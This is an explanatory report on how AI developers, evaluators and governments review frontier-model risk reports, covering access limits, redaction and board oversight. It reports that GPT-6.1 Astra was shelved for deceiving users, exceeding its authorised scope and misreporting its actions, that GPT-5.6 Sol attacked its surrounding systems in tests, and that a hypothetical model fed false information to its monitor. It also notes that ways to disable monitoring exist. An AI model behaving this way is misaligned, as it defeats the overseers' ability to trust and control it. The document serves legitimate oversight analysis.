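METR acknowledges weaknesses in the arrangement. A company could withdraw without public mention until it approved the use of its non-public information, so readers can't know whether a fifth company started and then left. METR disclosed a redaction only if it considered the missing material highly relevant to its conclusions, and the report omits some interesting supporting details without a note. METR also dropped some unflattering claims that it thought were neither solidly defensible nor particularly relevant. It tried not to invite comparisons between companies,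 so a regulator can't learn from the public report which of the four had the weakest monitoring.

METR acknowledges that its need for good relations with the companies influenced these choices, but stands by its conclusions. The main finding seems credible, partly because it is unflattering to the companies. But the companies had more reason to remove embarrassing facts than reassuring ones, so the published details probably make them look somewhat better than the full evidence would.

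### Testing by governments

AISI, a research organisation within the British government, tests models from companies that cooperate voluntarily. On 1 December 2026 it published results from Zero Energy, the hardest simulated company network it had built. AISI's *Cyber Testing of GPT-6.2 Astra and GPT-6 Astra* (2026) describes a network whose security design had passed a review and in which staff had not deliberately planted any way to break in. They switched off the models' cyber safeguards to measure what the models could do.

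AISI's *GPT-6 Astra and GPT-6.2 Astra solve Zero Energy* (2026) reports that the two OpenAI models broke into the network without human help in every completed run, while the earlier GPT-5.6 Sol never succeeded. GPT-6.2 Astra succeeded in all 12 of its runs. Thesis9's *Can GPT-6.2 Astra Hack a Network on Its Own?* (2026) reports that the fastest run took 5 hours and 18 minutes and cost about $50 in computing. As recently as April, the first model to complete AISI's easier simulation of a small, weakly defended network, Claude Mythos Preview, succeeded in only 3 of 10 attempts.

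If the runs were independent, 12 successes in 12 runs put the 95% lower limit on the success rate at about 78%. That figure applies only to this network under these conditions, in which no security team was trying to stop the model and a setup error gave it a head start. A company with alert defenders might do considerably better, but AISI's test can't show how much.

Before the release of Astra, OpenAI said it could not rule out the "Critical" level for cybersecurity under its safety framework, and AISI says its results support that rating for both models. A model reaches this level if it can do either of two things without human help at each step. The first is to find previously unknown flaws of every severity in many well-protected, real-world critical systems and develop working attacks on them. The second is to plan and carry out a new kind of attack on a hardened target from start to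 finish, given only a broad goal.

The evidence mainly supports the condition about complete attacks. The models found their own way into a network with serious protections, though people could reasonably disagree about whether a network with no active defenders counts as a hardened target. The evidence on flaws in real systems is more mixed. *Assessing GPT-6 Astra*, by the private evaluator Irregular, reports tests on real software and hardware. GPT-6 Astra succeeded on 39% of the "Hard" challenges, up from 17% for GPT-5.6 Sol, but neither model solved any at the "Elite" level. These results are compatible with AISI's because OpenAI's threshold requires only one of the two conditions. Readers can work this out because OpenAI published its definition. If OpenAI had said only that Astra posed a "serious" cyber risk, they could not have told which test mattered more.

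Neither evaluation settles whether OpenAI should have released the models. AISI measured what the models could do with their cyber safeguards off, but the risk to the public also depends on how well those safeguards work, which a separate red team needs to test. The results were still useful to people outside OpenAI. Constantin (2026) reported in *GPT-6.2 Astra ‘blew through’ the UK’s hardest cyber test in five hours* that the National Cyber Security Centre responded by saying organisations must reassess their resilience now.

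The American counterpart is the Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI), in the Commerce Department. In late 2024, its predecessor and AISI jointly tested an upgraded Claude 3.5 Sonnet and OpenAI's o1 before their release. CAISI tests OpenAI's and Anthropic's safeguards and also assesses foreign models. In July 2026, CAISI and AISI published a preliminary assessment of Kimi K3, from the Chinese company Moonshot AI, and found that the model trailed the leading closed American models in cyber ability. The public can read such findings, but not the results of the classified cyber testing that the president ordered in June.

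Government testers don't depend on developers for money, but they need developers' cooperation to see unreleased models. Brundage and colleagues doubt that governments can hire enough specialists or move fast enough to do most of this work, so they propose that private auditors do it under public supervision.

### Why companies limit access

Companies worry most about leaks. Someone who knows how a filter works and where it fails could pass that knowledge to attackers. Evaluators who can read a model's word probabilities may be able to work out its size and design. Those who test several companies' models could accidentally reveal one company's methods to another. A dishonest evaluator could also use a version without safeguards to plan a real attack. Sometimes the law restricts access too. For example, export controls can prevent foreign nationals from seeing certain information.

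Other industries protect comparable secrets with temporary accounts, logs of what each visitor opened, supervised reading rooms and contracts that penalise leaks. A developer can also let evaluators study a model's internals through a controlled connection, so that the weights never leave its servers. Evaluators can also take precautions. METR (2026) sorts information into six levels of confidentiality. At the strictest levels, only the researchers directly involved know about an unreleased model, and they refer to it by a codename.

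Some technical solutions are less mature. Anthropic, AISI and the non-profit OpenMined have tried secure enclaves, protected hardware that lets an evaluator test a model without seeing it and without the company seeing the tests. Brundage and colleagues note that these trials have so far used only small systems that were not in commercial use. A company therefore still has a reasonable argument for refusing full access to the internals of its best model.

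Testing can also be dangerous. An evaluator who runs a powerful hacking model with its safeguards off needs very good containment, and AISI's incident in the summer showed that even a well-funded government body can fail at this. OpenAI said after the incident that it wanted to keep rigorous independent evaluation while testing practices catch up with the models. In October AISI described improvements to its security and acknowledged that work remained. A developer can fairly insist on inspecting an evaluator's containment before handing over such a model, if it holds its own test teams to the same standard.

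The cost of staff time is a weaker reason. Developers need staff to set up accounts, answer questions and supervise visitors, and the people who can do this are often busy with the launch. Charnock and colleagues suggest appointing one person to coordinate each evaluation and using standard terms, so that the two sides don't have to negotiate from scratch each time. Delaying the launch may cost far more than the staff time, which is probably the main reason evaluators get so few days.

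Security is a strong reason to restrict access to a model's internals and to detailed knowledge of its filters. It does little to justify giving an evaluator who already has a version without safeguards one week with it instead of four, or letting the company decide whether the evaluator's conclusions are published.

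## Review and approval inside the company

Before a company acts on a risk report, colleagues who did not write it look for mistakes, and someone with authority decides whether to accept the risk it describes. This internal review is the last check that can easily change the decision, because an outside reviewer may find the same mistake a month later, when customers already have the model.

The people who write a risk assessment are badly placed to judge it. They chose both the threat models and the tests, so an attack they never thought of is missing from both, and rereading the draft won't reveal it. They may also have spent months building the safeguards they are now rating.

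Extra reviewers help most when they can see the evidence for themselves. Suppose each reviewer has a 40% chance of noticing a flaw. Three reviewers reading independently will all miss it about 22% of the time. But if the flaw shows up only in the test transcripts and all three read only the authors' summary, none of them will notice it.

Anthropic's October 2025 pilot report on sabotage is a good example of review that had consequences. Bowman and three other named authors wrote it, and Daniel Ziegler and Evan Hubinger of the company's Alignment Stress-Testing team wrote the internal review. They and METR's reviewers saw evidence that was not in the report. Both teams accepted the overall risk rating but doubted some of the arguments and evidence behind it. Bowman and colleagues substantially revised their threat models as a result. What they learned also supported changes to Anthropic's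 training meant to keep its models' written reasoning honest and easy to monitor.

This process took time, so the report described the risks as of that summer and dealt mainly with Claude Opus 4, which had been Anthropic's best model when drafting began. The authors put completeness ahead of speed, but they still published before resolving some disagreements that they thought more discussion could have settled. A company could hardly fit a review like that between a model's final build and its launch.

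### Heron under Anthropic's procedure

If Heron's developer adopted the procedure in Anthropic's Responsible Scaling Policy, its subject experts would assess the risks and draft the report. They would then ask colleagues, and usually trusted outsiders, to look for weak methods, gaps in the analysis and claims that need more evidence. During this review, the head of biosecurity could argue for two more weeks of testing the changed filter.

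The draft goes to the chief executive and the Responsible Scaling Officer, who is in charge of carrying out the policy. They also receive the colleagues' comments, so they can read the objections in the critics' own words. They decide whether the assessment is good enough and what to do with the model. Anthropic's procedure does not cover what happens if they disagree.

After approving the report, they promptly send it, with their decision and the internal comments, to the board and the Long-Term Benefit Trust, an independent body that appoints some of Anthropic's directors. Neither body normally has to agree. Heron's chief executive approved the release on Friday 11 June 2027, and the launch was on Tuesday 15 June. Even if the papers went out that evening, the directors had one working day to read them and object.

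The board and the Trust must both approve the report if marginal risk plays "a major role" in the decision to go ahead. If Heron's developer had justified the launch mainly by pointing to a rival's equally dangerous model, both would have had to approve the report first. But the policy does not specify who judges whether the role is major. If the chief executive and the officer make that judgment, they decide whether they need approval from the board and the Trust.

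Between reports, the officer approves individual development and deployment decisions. When the company starts using a particularly risky internal model during that time, the next report has to explain how the company made that decision and whether it still looks reasonable. This requirement is useful, but staff may have been using the model for months by the time the report is written.

In April 2026 Anthropic gave the Trust the power to request an external review of a risk report and to approve the choice of reviewers. If the Trust doubts a report, it can therefore bring in outsiders without first persuading the chief executive, but the procedure does not delay a release during the review.

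### OpenAI and Google DeepMind

At OpenAI, staff prepare two documents for the Safety Advisory Group, which consists of leaders from across the company. The Capabilities Report covers what the model can do. The Safeguards Report describes the ways the model could cause severe harm, the protections against each, how well those protections work and how much risk remains. According to OpenAI's *Preparedness Framework* (2025), the group can recommend deployment, ask for more evidence, or find the safeguards insufficient and suggest changes. It may also ask independent experts for an opinion.

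The chief executive, or someone the chief executive designates, then decides. The same leadership appoints the group's chair and its members, who serve for a year at a time, and can decide without the group, which has no power to "filibuster". OpenAI presumably included that rule so that a slow committee could not block a launch indefinitely, but it also lets leadership go ahead without waiting for advice it expects to dislike.

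OpenAI's board can reverse a decision or order a different course. Its Safety and Security Committee can review decisions and demand reports, and OpenAI (2025) told the Paris AI summit that the committee could delay a release until safety concerns were resolved. Formally, this is a stronger check than Anthropic's ordinary procedure, which only requires informing the board. But OpenAI's framework does not require the committee to vote on each release, so the check depends on the committee hearing about a problem in time.

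OpenAI wrote its *Frontier Governance Framework* to meet the legal requirements in California and the EU. The framework adds a written justification for accepting the risk, which the EU's Code requires. The board of OpenAI Ireland, the subsidiary responsible for the models in the EU, oversees systemic risk there. Someone trying to establish who was responsible for a European release may therefore need the minutes of two boards.

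The February 2025 version of Google DeepMind's framework named three standing councils that could review and approve the company's plan once a model came close to a dangerous capability: the AGI Safety Council, the Responsibility and Safety Council, and Google's Trust & Safety Compliance Council. A model that had reached such a capability could go to general release only after an appropriate governance body found its safety case adequate. The framework did not specify which council would handle which case. Google DeepMind has since revised it, so these arrangements may have changed.

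| | Anthropic | OpenAI | Google DeepMind (February 2025) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Who drafts | Subject experts on the staff | Staff | Staff |
| Who advises | Colleagues, and usually trusted outsiders | Safety Advisory Group, with outside experts if it wants them | No separate advisory body named |
| Who decides | Chief executive and Responsible Scaling Officer | Chief executive or a designated person | One or more of the councils |
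| Who can overrule | Board and Trust must approve if marginal risk plays a major role; otherwise no stated veto | Board | Not specified |
| What staff write down | Risk report, internal comments and the decision | Both reports, the group's decision and reasoning, and a justification for accepting the risk | Response plan and safety case |

### The model OpenAI did not release

On 28 September 2026 the Wall Street Journal reported that OpenAI had scrapped the release of GPT-6.1 Astra, planned for October, and OpenAI confirmed it the same day. The company had been releasing models very quickly. Gangwar (2026) recounts in *OpenAI cancels GPT-6.1 Astra because it lied, cheated, and accessed apps* that it had launched GPT-6 Astra earlier that month and two more models the week before. People expected GPT-6.1 Astra to be much better at handling tasks without human help.

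Saachi Jain, OpenAI's head of safety systems, gave the reasons for shelving the model in a statement to the media. The model showed what the company considered high levels of deception, and it would go beyond what it had been asked to do without checking back, as Ray (2026) reported in *OpenAI Shelves Newest AI Model After It 'Didn’t Quite Meet the Bar'*. Kanchwala (2026), in *'More Deceptive Than Predecessor'*, adds that it did worse than its predecessor on two evaluations, one on staying within the authorised scope of a task and the other on reporting the actions it had taken. Those are serious faults in a model meant to work unsupervised, because a user who isn't watching has to rely on the model's own account of what it did.

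Deception matters under the Preparedness Framework even though it is not one of the three kinds of danger for which the framework sets thresholds. Once a model is dangerous enough in one of those three areas, OpenAI's safeguards must withstand any tendency of the model to undermine them. OpenAI had rated GPT-6 Astra "Critical" for cybersecurity on 1 September, and an improved version would presumably have received the same rating.

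The public reasons don't make clear what "the bar" was. GPT-6 Astra had set a high standard in an OpenAI test based on the Hugging Face break-in. The test gave models a chance to attack the surrounding systems instead of solving their task. GPT-6 Astra never tried to, while GPT-5.6 Sol, with its production safeguards off, tried in 56% of the tests. If the rule was that a new model must not be worse than the last one, GPT-6.1 Astra could have failed it while still behaving better than GPT-5.6 Sol, which OpenAI had released. If the rule was a fixed limit on deception, outsiders would learn more from the limit itself than from the fact that one model exceeded it.

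They also can't tell from Jain's reasons what the Safety Advisory Group recommended or whether the board took part. American state law does not require OpenAI to disclose this, because it never deployed the model. OpenAI had volunteered information more quickly in August, when its staff concluded one evening that they could not rule out Critical cyber capabilities in Astra and the company published that conclusion the next day in *Responding to the next frontier of critical cyber capabilities* (2026). With GPT-6.1 Astra, its confirmation came after a newspaper report.

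This is still good evidence that internal testing can stop a planned launch. But OpenAI could probably bear the cost because GPT-6 Astra was already on sale and the company released GPT-6.2 Astra in November. Holding back a flagship with nothing to sell in its place would be a harder test.

OpenAI paused some of GPT-6 Astra's training for two weeks after the Hugging Face incident, held back a large training run until 28 August and delayed parts of the release. It then judged the safeguards sufficient. The 2025 framework calls for a halt to further development of a Critical model until the company has specified adequate safeguards, and OpenAI's account describes delays to "parts" of Astra's development. Whether the company kept its rule depends on when it recognised the danger and when it specified the safeguards, and an internal reviewer could look up both dates.

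OpenAI is also moving some review earlier. According to its safety overview, GPT-6 Astra had to pass an alignment evaluation before staff could use it. On the day the company confirmed the cancellation, OpenAI's *Towards safety cases for frontier AI training* argued that companies should have to produce structured safety documentation before continuing any frontier reinforcement learning run, a stage of training in which a model learns by trial and reward. Under such a rule, Heron's developer would have had to write down its reasoning well before engineers began using the model in March. OpenAI describes full safety cases as an aspiration and is still writing the rules.

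### Reporting a breach from inside

Review can also fail because someone skips it, and staff are the most likely to notice. Anthropic lets them report possible breaches of its policy anonymously or by name. They can choose from at least two recipients, including the Responsible Scaling Officer and an executive who does not report to that officer. The company promises to investigate promptly, record the report and the findings, correct any breach and protect the person who reported it from retaliation. California law separately protects safety staff.

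Anthropic's board gets quarterly updates on these reports, including those the company found baseless. If a report proves correct and involves a material safety risk, the company must tell the board promptly and may also tell the public.

The choice of recipients matters because the same officer proposes changes to the policy, interprets it, approves decisions under it and receives complaints that somebody broke it. At least one recipient must therefore be a board member when a complaint concerns the officer's own conduct. The policy has no similar rule for complaints about the chief executive, and the alternative executive presumably works for the chief executive too. Such a complaint may not reach the directors until the quarterly update.

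OpenAI's framework is less detailed. Any employee can raise a concern about a violation under its separate Raising Concerns Policy, and OpenAI promises to track and investigate reports and correct proven breaches. Employees can also ask for a summary of the test results and the advisory group's recommendation, with limits for very sensitive material. This helps staff recognize and report cases where leadership ignored a recommendation.

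Some employees will want to go public, perhaps after leaving. A non-disparagement clause, which is a promise not to criticise the company, could prevent that. Anthropic has promised not to impose such clauses on employees, former employees or job candidates in a way that could discourage them from publicly raising safety concerns. Anyone offered an agreement with such a clause may still raise those concerns and disclose that the clause exists. If the clause were secret, outsiders could mistake a former employee's silence for approval. The promise concerns criticism, so ordinary duties to protect confidential information presumably still apply. For example, a former employee could say that a review was rushed but might not be free to publish the test results that prove it.

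### How review fails, and what it leaves in the record

Deadline pressure is the easiest failure to detect, because it shows in dates and sample sizes. Heron's record shows 300 attacks on the old filter, then only 60 on the changed one, and an approval four days before the launch. An auditor should check when the company fixed the launch date and whether the tests shrank as it approached. Another sign is critical comments that someone marked as resolved without changing the report. Speed alone is weak evidence of deadline pressure, since OpenAI reached its August conclusion about Astra within days of the test results.

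It is harder to spot reviewers who held back because they report to the head of the product. Their comments may deal only with wording, or the risk estimate may fall from one draft to the next without any new evidence. An auditor can see this only if the company keeps the drafts and records who each reviewer reported to. The lack of any objections should also raise suspicion when the evidence is as mixed as Heron's.

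OpenAI's arrangement carries a similar risk, since leadership could decline to reappoint an adviser who objects too often. Comparing several years of membership lists with each adviser's views would reveal such a pattern, but the framework provides for a record of only the group's decision and reasoning. Because the chair makes any final decision the group needs, a narrow split could look the same in that record as full agreement.

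An auditor can tell from the timestamps on the board's papers whether the board was informed too late. Under Anthropic's procedure, the board is normally informed after the approval, so that order is not a breach. The auditor should instead compare the date the directors received the papers with the release date, and check the minutes for questions. If the directors only "noted" Heron's report on 20 June, they had no part in the decision to launch on 15 June.

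### Can internal review bind the company?

Sceptics argue that no internal body can hold a company back once a delay becomes expensive enough. The executives under commercial pressure appoint the reviewers, make the decision and can propose looser rules. At Anthropic, the chief executive and the Responsible Scaling Officer propose changes to the policy, and the board approves them after consulting the Trust. *OpenAI seizes on rogue AI fears, pinkie promises it's being responsible* (Siddiqui, 2026) reports that OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, talked to staff in September 2026 about a voluntary safety pause coordinated with rival companies. His interest in having rivals join suggests he thinks stopping alone would be costly.

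Fortune (2025) reported criticism of a clause in OpenAI's framework that lets the company adjust its requirements if a competitor releases a high-risk system without comparable safeguards. To use the clause, OpenAI must rigorously confirm what the competitor did, judge that the change would not meaningfully increase the overall risk, announce the change and remain more protective than the competitor. The clause does not require board approval, whereas Anthropic requires it when a similar argument plays a major role.

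California can fine a large developer for not following its own framework, but OpenAI would not clearly break its framework if leadership bypassed the advisory group. OpenAI's Californian framework refers readers to the Preparedness Framework for details of how it governs deployment, and that document allows leadership to decide without the group.

Defenders of internal review reply that insiders know things that outsiders don't, such as which tests the company dropped, what earlier drafts said and how a model behaved halfway through training. Insiders can also act the same day, while outside evaluators often get a week with a nearly finished model. OpenAI's own staff found the deception in GPT-6.1 Astra, and if they had missed it, customers might have been the next to find it.

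Knowing about a danger does not give reviewers the power to stop a launch, though the defenders are right about what insiders know. GPT-6.1 Astra shows that OpenAI will cancel a release when its leadership accepts the safety staff's findings, but not what would have happened if Altman had wanted to release it anyway. A documented case of a board overruling its chief executive over safety would be much better evidence that these bodies can bind a company.

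Companies could make such a reversal more likely, with little delay, by giving directors the file a fixed time before launch. If Heron's board had been entitled to five full weekdays with the file, the launch would have moved from 15 June to 21 June.

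## Who receives which version, and what may be redacted

Reviewers need details to find mistakes in a risk report, but the same details would help attackers and competitors, so a developer has to prepare several versions. The safest method is to write the full text first, then remove passages for each kind of reader. If staff write the versions separately, the public may get a different argument from the one the chief executive approved.

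### What each reader should see

The table shows how Heron's developer might divide its report. "Summary" means the findings without the details that would help an attacker or a competitor.

| Reader | Risk argument and test results | Weaknesses in the safeguards | Model design and training methods | Decision and dissent | Why |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Regulator | Full | Full | Full where the argument depends on them | Full | It judges whether the company met its duties |
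| Company board | Full | Summary | Summary | Full | Directors answer for the decision but don't need to know how to beat the filter |
| Internal reviewers | Full | Full | Full | Full, in draft | They look for errors before anyone approves the report |
| Wider staff | Full, except dangerous biology | Summary | Summary | Full, without dissenters' names | They can compare the report with what they see at work |
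| Outside reviewers | Full | Full | Full where the argument depends on them | Full | Other readers rely on their judgement |
| Red team | Only the claims it will test | Full for half the testers, nothing at first for the rest | Nothing | Nothing | It needs targets, not the reasons for release |
| Auditor | Full, with the underlying records | Full | Enough to check each claim | Full, with minutes | It compares claims with records |
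| Public | Summary, with scores and uncertainty | Summary: how many, how serious, whether fixed | Nothing | Summary, naming the decision-maker | It bears the risk, but it includes attackers and competitors |

The developer splits the red team so that half of it searches without being steered by the list of known weaknesses.

The law entitles the EU's AI Office to nearly everything in the regulator's row, but gives California and New York only incident reports, summaries of internal-use assessments and whatever the company publishes.

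### Anthropic's grounds for redaction

Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy Version 3.4* (2026) promises to keep redactions to a minimum and lists four reasons for making them. Heron's developer could use each of them:

- **Law.** A contract may forbid the company to name the laboratory that ran its trial. Export controls and national security rules also count.
- **Intellectual property.** The company could remove its method for training the filter.
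- **Public safety.** It could remove the wording of an attack that partly worked.
- **Privacy.** It could remove the name of the head of biosecurity.

Anthropic may also redact for reasons that are not on the list. Intellectual property is probably the easiest listed reason to stretch, because it includes "other confidential business information". Anthropic used a stricter test in its pilot report on sabotage (Anthropic, 2025) and its April 2026 report on Mythos Preview. It removed commercially sensitive text only where the benefit to the public did not justify revealing it, a condition that the policy's list does not include.

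Decisions to redact for public safety now have to consider AI models as readers. Models learn from text on the web, so a public description of how to evade a company's monitoring could teach a future model to do it. Anthropic disclosed in August that some simple methods can disable its monitoring of its internal AI use, but it described them only in the unredacted version, to keep them out of search indexes and training data (thezvi, 2026, *Anthropic Risk Report*).

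Anthropic must disclose every redaction in the public version. It aims to justify each one briefly, but warns that the justification will often be very general. California's law has a similar rule for the documents it requires. A disclosure can still contain very little. One item in the contents list of Anthropic's February report reads only "[Appendix redacted]", and the next appendix starts on the same page, so readers can't tell how much the company removed. When Anthropic introduced the disclosure rule in July, it said its previous Risk Report already met the standard.

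Outside reviewers get a much fuller version. Anthropic may withhold text from them only to obey a legal prohibition or protect its legal rights, for example if sharing a secret would endanger its right to treat that secret as confidential. It may not withhold text merely because the text is sensitive or might leak. The reviewers cannot publish confidential facts such as a model's architecture, cost or size, but they are otherwise free to criticise the report and Anthropic's conduct during the review.

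The reviewers also have to judge the redactions. They describe the general nature and scope of the missing material, and consider whether they accept the company's stated reasons and whether it has balanced its own interests fairly against society's interest in transparency. They say whether any redaction matters to their disagreements with the report, which is especially useful to the public because it shows whether those disagreements depend on redacted evidence.

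### When a report is "significantly redacted"

Anthropic calls a report significantly redacted if a reasonable outside safety researcher would consider the missing information important in judging the overall risk, and if its absence prevents someone who has only the public version from meaningfully assessing whether they agree with the conclusions. The chief executive, the Responsible Scaling Officer, the board or the Long-Term Benefit Trust can make this finding.

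The finding makes a full outside review compulsory only if the report also covers a "highly capable" model. Anthropic calls a model highly capable if it concludes that the model has crossed its threshold for automated AI research. The threshold is crossed if Anthropic's models could replace all its research scientists and engineers at a competitive cost, or if the pace of AI progress has doubled, plausibly because of automation. If Anthropic decides that no model qualifies, it can publish a report that outsiders cannot assess, and no outside review is required unless the Trust requests one.

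Anthropic revised the threshold in July, which affects this rule. If AI tools double the speed of research but other obstacles slow it by the same amount, overall progress stays constant and the threshold is not crossed. Even a heavily redacted report would then not trigger a compulsory review.

The company's conclusion about the threshold can also be wrong. In August Anthropic concluded that its models had not crossed it, but METR's *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026) calls it plausible that they had. METR had received a private version of the report anyway, so the public still got an outside review. A better rule would require outside review of any significantly redacted report, because the redactions may conceal evidence that a model is highly capable.

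### From all regular staff to 200 employees

Under Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy Version 3.0* (2026), which took effect in February, the company's regular-clearance staff were to receive the final report without redactions. Version 3.4, which took effect in July, guarantees the unredacted report only to a smaller group.

| | Version 3.0 | Version 3.4 |
|---|---|---|
| Unredacted report | Regular-clearance staff | At least 200 employees |
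| Minimally redacted report | No separate staff version | All regular-clearance staff |
| Grounds for public redactions | The four above | The same four |
| Disclosure of public redactions | No explicit duty | Company discloses each one and aims to justify it |
| Outside reviewers | No provision for dividing the report | Different reviewers may take different sections, if at least one sees each section |

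Anthropic explained that some information may be important to the risk assessment but too sensitive to share with a growing workforce. This concern is reasonable, because restricting who can read the full report leaves fewer accounts through which an attacker could steal it. The restriction may also make the full report more candid, since its writers have a reason to omit a secret if every colleague will read it.

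The change weakens a check that both versions rely on, in which many employees see the unredacted report and can object if the public version is misleading. Suppose four of a company's 4,000 employees know that a paragraph is wrong. If the company picked 200 readers at random, the chance of including any of the four would be only about 19%.

The policy does not specify how Anthropic will choose them, though it presumably won't pick at random. Specialists in the subject are more likely to spot a mistake, but some may have helped write the report, so a good group would include specialists from teams that had no part in it. Anthropic could also ask the group for its views on the redactions, as it did with the internal and external reviewers of its sabotage report on Claude Opus 4.6.

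The only check available to everyone else is that an employee can compare the staff version with the redactions marked in the public version and see roughly where the company withholds text from its employees.

Dividing the report among outside reviewers has a similar drawback. A biologist can concentrate on biological weapons, but the reviewers may miss contradictions between sections. Heron's biology section might assume that attackers will face the filter, while its security section says that a state could steal the weights and run the model without it.

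### One paragraph for three readers

Suppose a contract allows Heron's developer to name the laboratory that ran its trial only to public authorities. The regulator receives this paragraph:

> Harrow Lane Laboratory gave 80 novices a planning task on the pathogen in Annex B. The 40 with unfiltered Heron scored 58%, and the 40 with only the internet scored 31%. The difference of 27 points (95% interval 18 to 36) exceeds our threshold of 15. Heron helped most at stages 3 and 5, where it corrected the mistakes in Annex C. With the filter on, 300 outside attempts produced no usable protocol, but two got partial answers about stage 5 using the method in Annex D. After we changed the filter on 1 June, all 60 new attempts failed, so the upper limit on the success rate is 5% per attempt.

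The outside reviewer's copy omits the laboratory's name and marks everything that the public will not see:

> A laboratory [name removed: contract] gave 80 novices a planning task on the pathogen in Annex B [not public: safety]. The 40 with unfiltered Heron scored 58%, and the 40 with only the internet scored 31%. The difference of 27 points (95% interval: 18 to 36) exceeded our threshold of 15. Heron helped most at stages 3 and 5, where it corrected the mistakes in Annex C [not public: safety]. With the filter on, none of 300 outside attempts produced a usable protocol, but two got partial answers about stage 5, using the method in Annex D [stage and method not public: safety]. We changed the filter on 1 June, and all 60 new attempts failed, so the upper limit on the success rate is 5% per attempt.

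The public reads:

> An outside laboratory gave 80 novices a planning task on a dangerous pathogen. The 40 with unfiltered Heron scored 58% and the 40 with only the internet scored 31%, a difference of 27 points (95% interval: 18 to 36). This exceeds our threshold of 15 points, so Heron needs strong safeguards. With the filter on, 300 outside attempts produced no usable protocol, though two got partial answers. After we changed the filter on 1 June, all 60 new attempts failed, so the upper limit on the success rate is 5% per attempt. We removed the laboratory's name because of a contract. For public safety, we also removed the pathogen's name, the stages where Heron helped most and the method behind the partial answers. Our outside reviewers saw everything except the laboratory's name.

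A member of the public can confirm that Heron crossed the threshold and can calculate the 5% from the 60 failures, but must rely on the outside reviewer's opinion of how close the two partial answers came to a usable protocol.

The developer has removed the method behind those answers but kept the fact that they occurred. Without that fact, the original filter would have looked better than it was. A developer can test a redaction by deleting the passage and checking whether the conclusion still follows from the rest. If it doesn't, the developer can put back a less specific version or say that the conclusion depends on evidence the public cannot see. In its review of Anthropic's February report, METR tried to indicate where its own conclusions drew on non-public evidence.

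### The incident missing from the August report

Anthropic asked an instance of Claude Mythos 5 to check its draft assessment of misalignment for misrepresentations, omissions and excessive redaction. Misalignment means, roughly, a model acting against its developer's intentions or ethical standards. Claude could search internal documents, Slack channels and code, and took 24 minutes. The Next Web's *Anthropic ran 133 million contractor chats with its bioweapon filters off* (2026) recounts that Claude objected to the complete redaction of one incident, which it considered among the most informative about the models' alignment. Claude argued that Anthropic could have published an abstracted version, and wrote that "the public record is poorer for its absence".

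Anthropic gave Claude's review its own section in the report and called the criticisms fair, but still withheld the incident. Readers therefore know that something important may be missing, but not what happened or how serious it was.

Claude's objection deserves some weight because Claude had read the material and was criticising the company that made it. But Claude was also judging evidence about models like itself, as it acknowledged, and the company controlled what it could search. Its review is a good reason for somebody independent to read the material about the incident, but it can't replace an independent review.

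Thezvi took the number of failures Anthropic disclosed as a modestly good sign, provided that they were representative and the redacted ones would not change the picture much. It would be a bad sign if Anthropic was withholding worse ones. Anthropic calls the published failures a "representative sample", so others are missing besides the redacted ones. Thezvi's reasoning is sensible, but a public reader cannot find out which case is true.

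If Claude is right, the redaction seems to meet the first condition for a significantly redacted report. The second condition depends on whether readers can assess the conclusion without reading about the incident, and only someone who has read about it can judge that. The Trust could have asked for an outside review but had not done so when the report came out.

METR's reviewers did later read an internal version of the section. According to *Review of the "Misalignment in high-stakes settings" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (Jurkovic, Hua and Barnes, 2026), Anthropic could veto or redact their review, though it made no redactions. METR had better terms for its November review of the section on automated research, because it could disclose whether Anthropic had redacted the review and whether any finding depended significantly on the missing information. A similar statement about the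 August incident could help readers judge how much the redaction mattered without revealing what was redacted.

The company could also publish the incident in general terms. Heron's developer might describe the deception of March 2027 like this:

> In March, a model in internal use sent false information to a system that monitors it. This was not a test. Staff discovered it within ten days of starting to use the model, and no customer had access to the model. The incident raised our estimate of the risk of losing control of the model. We are withholding the method because other models could learn it, and will reconsider by 1 December.

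### Should companies publish widely or confide in experts?

Experts who work in confidence can examine raw transcripts and working attacks that nobody should publish. Preparing material for them can also expose mistakes. Anthropic's first search of its test records found Claude's attacks on three organisations. In August, staff assembling material for METR found some transcripts that the search had missed. These led Anthropic to a fourth incident, from January 2026, and the company then widened its search to about 481 million transcripts.

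Critics may also prefer to discuss some objections privately. Thezvi, for example, doubts part of Anthropic's argument that the risk from deliberately engineered misalignment is low, but chose not to give the details in public.

One reason to publish a risk assessment is that the company usually chooses which experts see it, and people outside that group may not know which questions to ask. In a follow-up letter to Anthropic, the office of Rep. Casar, a member of the US Congress, complained that the company had not fully explained whom it had told about the incidents, whether there were others beyond the three (there were), or which models and period its search of 141,006 test runs covered.

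Public readers also find problems. With no special access, thezvi pointed out that Anthropic's monitoring skips steps where a model doesn't use a software tool, although the model could use those steps to plan or to persuade someone. Thezvi also noticed that a filter for removing false alarms had, in two cases, removed most of the genuine ones. Publication also helps other developers. According to The Next Web, Anthropic disclosed its failures partly so that competitors would check for the same gaps.

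It is better for companies to publish results by default and share dangerous methods only with experts. A company that wants to withhold a result should have an outside reviewer confirm that this is necessary. Some results are temporarily dangerous to publish, because news that an attack partly worked encourages others to try it. Heron's developer could reasonably have waited to disclose the two partial answers until it changed the filter on 1 June, but it had little reason to keep them secret after the 60 new attempts failed.

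## Outside review of a finished risk report

Section 3.6 of Anthropic's Responsible Scaling Policy sets out how outside experts should review a finished risk report. METR's reviews of five of the company's risk arguments between October 2025 and November 2026 show how this has worked so far.

### The rules in section 3.6

Anthropic must arrange an outside review when a significantly redacted report covers a "highly capable" model, or when the Long-Term Benefit Trust requests one. The Trust can request a review of the whole report or only some sections, and the review can be public or private. A private review might reassure the Trust, but the public would learn nothing from it. The Trust did not use this power for the August 2026 report, and thezvi thinks it should at least do so next time.

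Reviewers need experience testing models for dangerous abilities and tendencies, and need to know how such tests can mislead. They also need reasons to be candid. Anthropic rules out teams whose revenue, reputation and success depend entirely on AI companies continuing to work with them, though this wouldn't exclude a firm that earns 90% of its income from such work.

The conflict-of-interest rules are stricter. The reviewing organisation, the people who do the review and anyone above them in the organisation may not have a financial interest in Anthropic. None of these people may be a relative, partner or housemate of anyone at Anthropic. Anthropic consults its board on the choice of reviewers and needs the Trust's approval.

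Anthropic sends the report to the reviewers within a week of sending it to the board and the Trust, and asks the reviewers to publish their comments within 30 days of receiving it. If Heron's developer followed this timetable, the board would get the report on 11 June 2027, the reviewers would get it by 18 June, and their comments would be due by 18 July, when Heron would have been on sale for 33 days. Anthropic says it will try to move towards finishing the review before the board and the Trust consider the report, and that it may later require this.

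The reviewers answer four questions about the substance:

- Does the report contain enough information to assess the risks?
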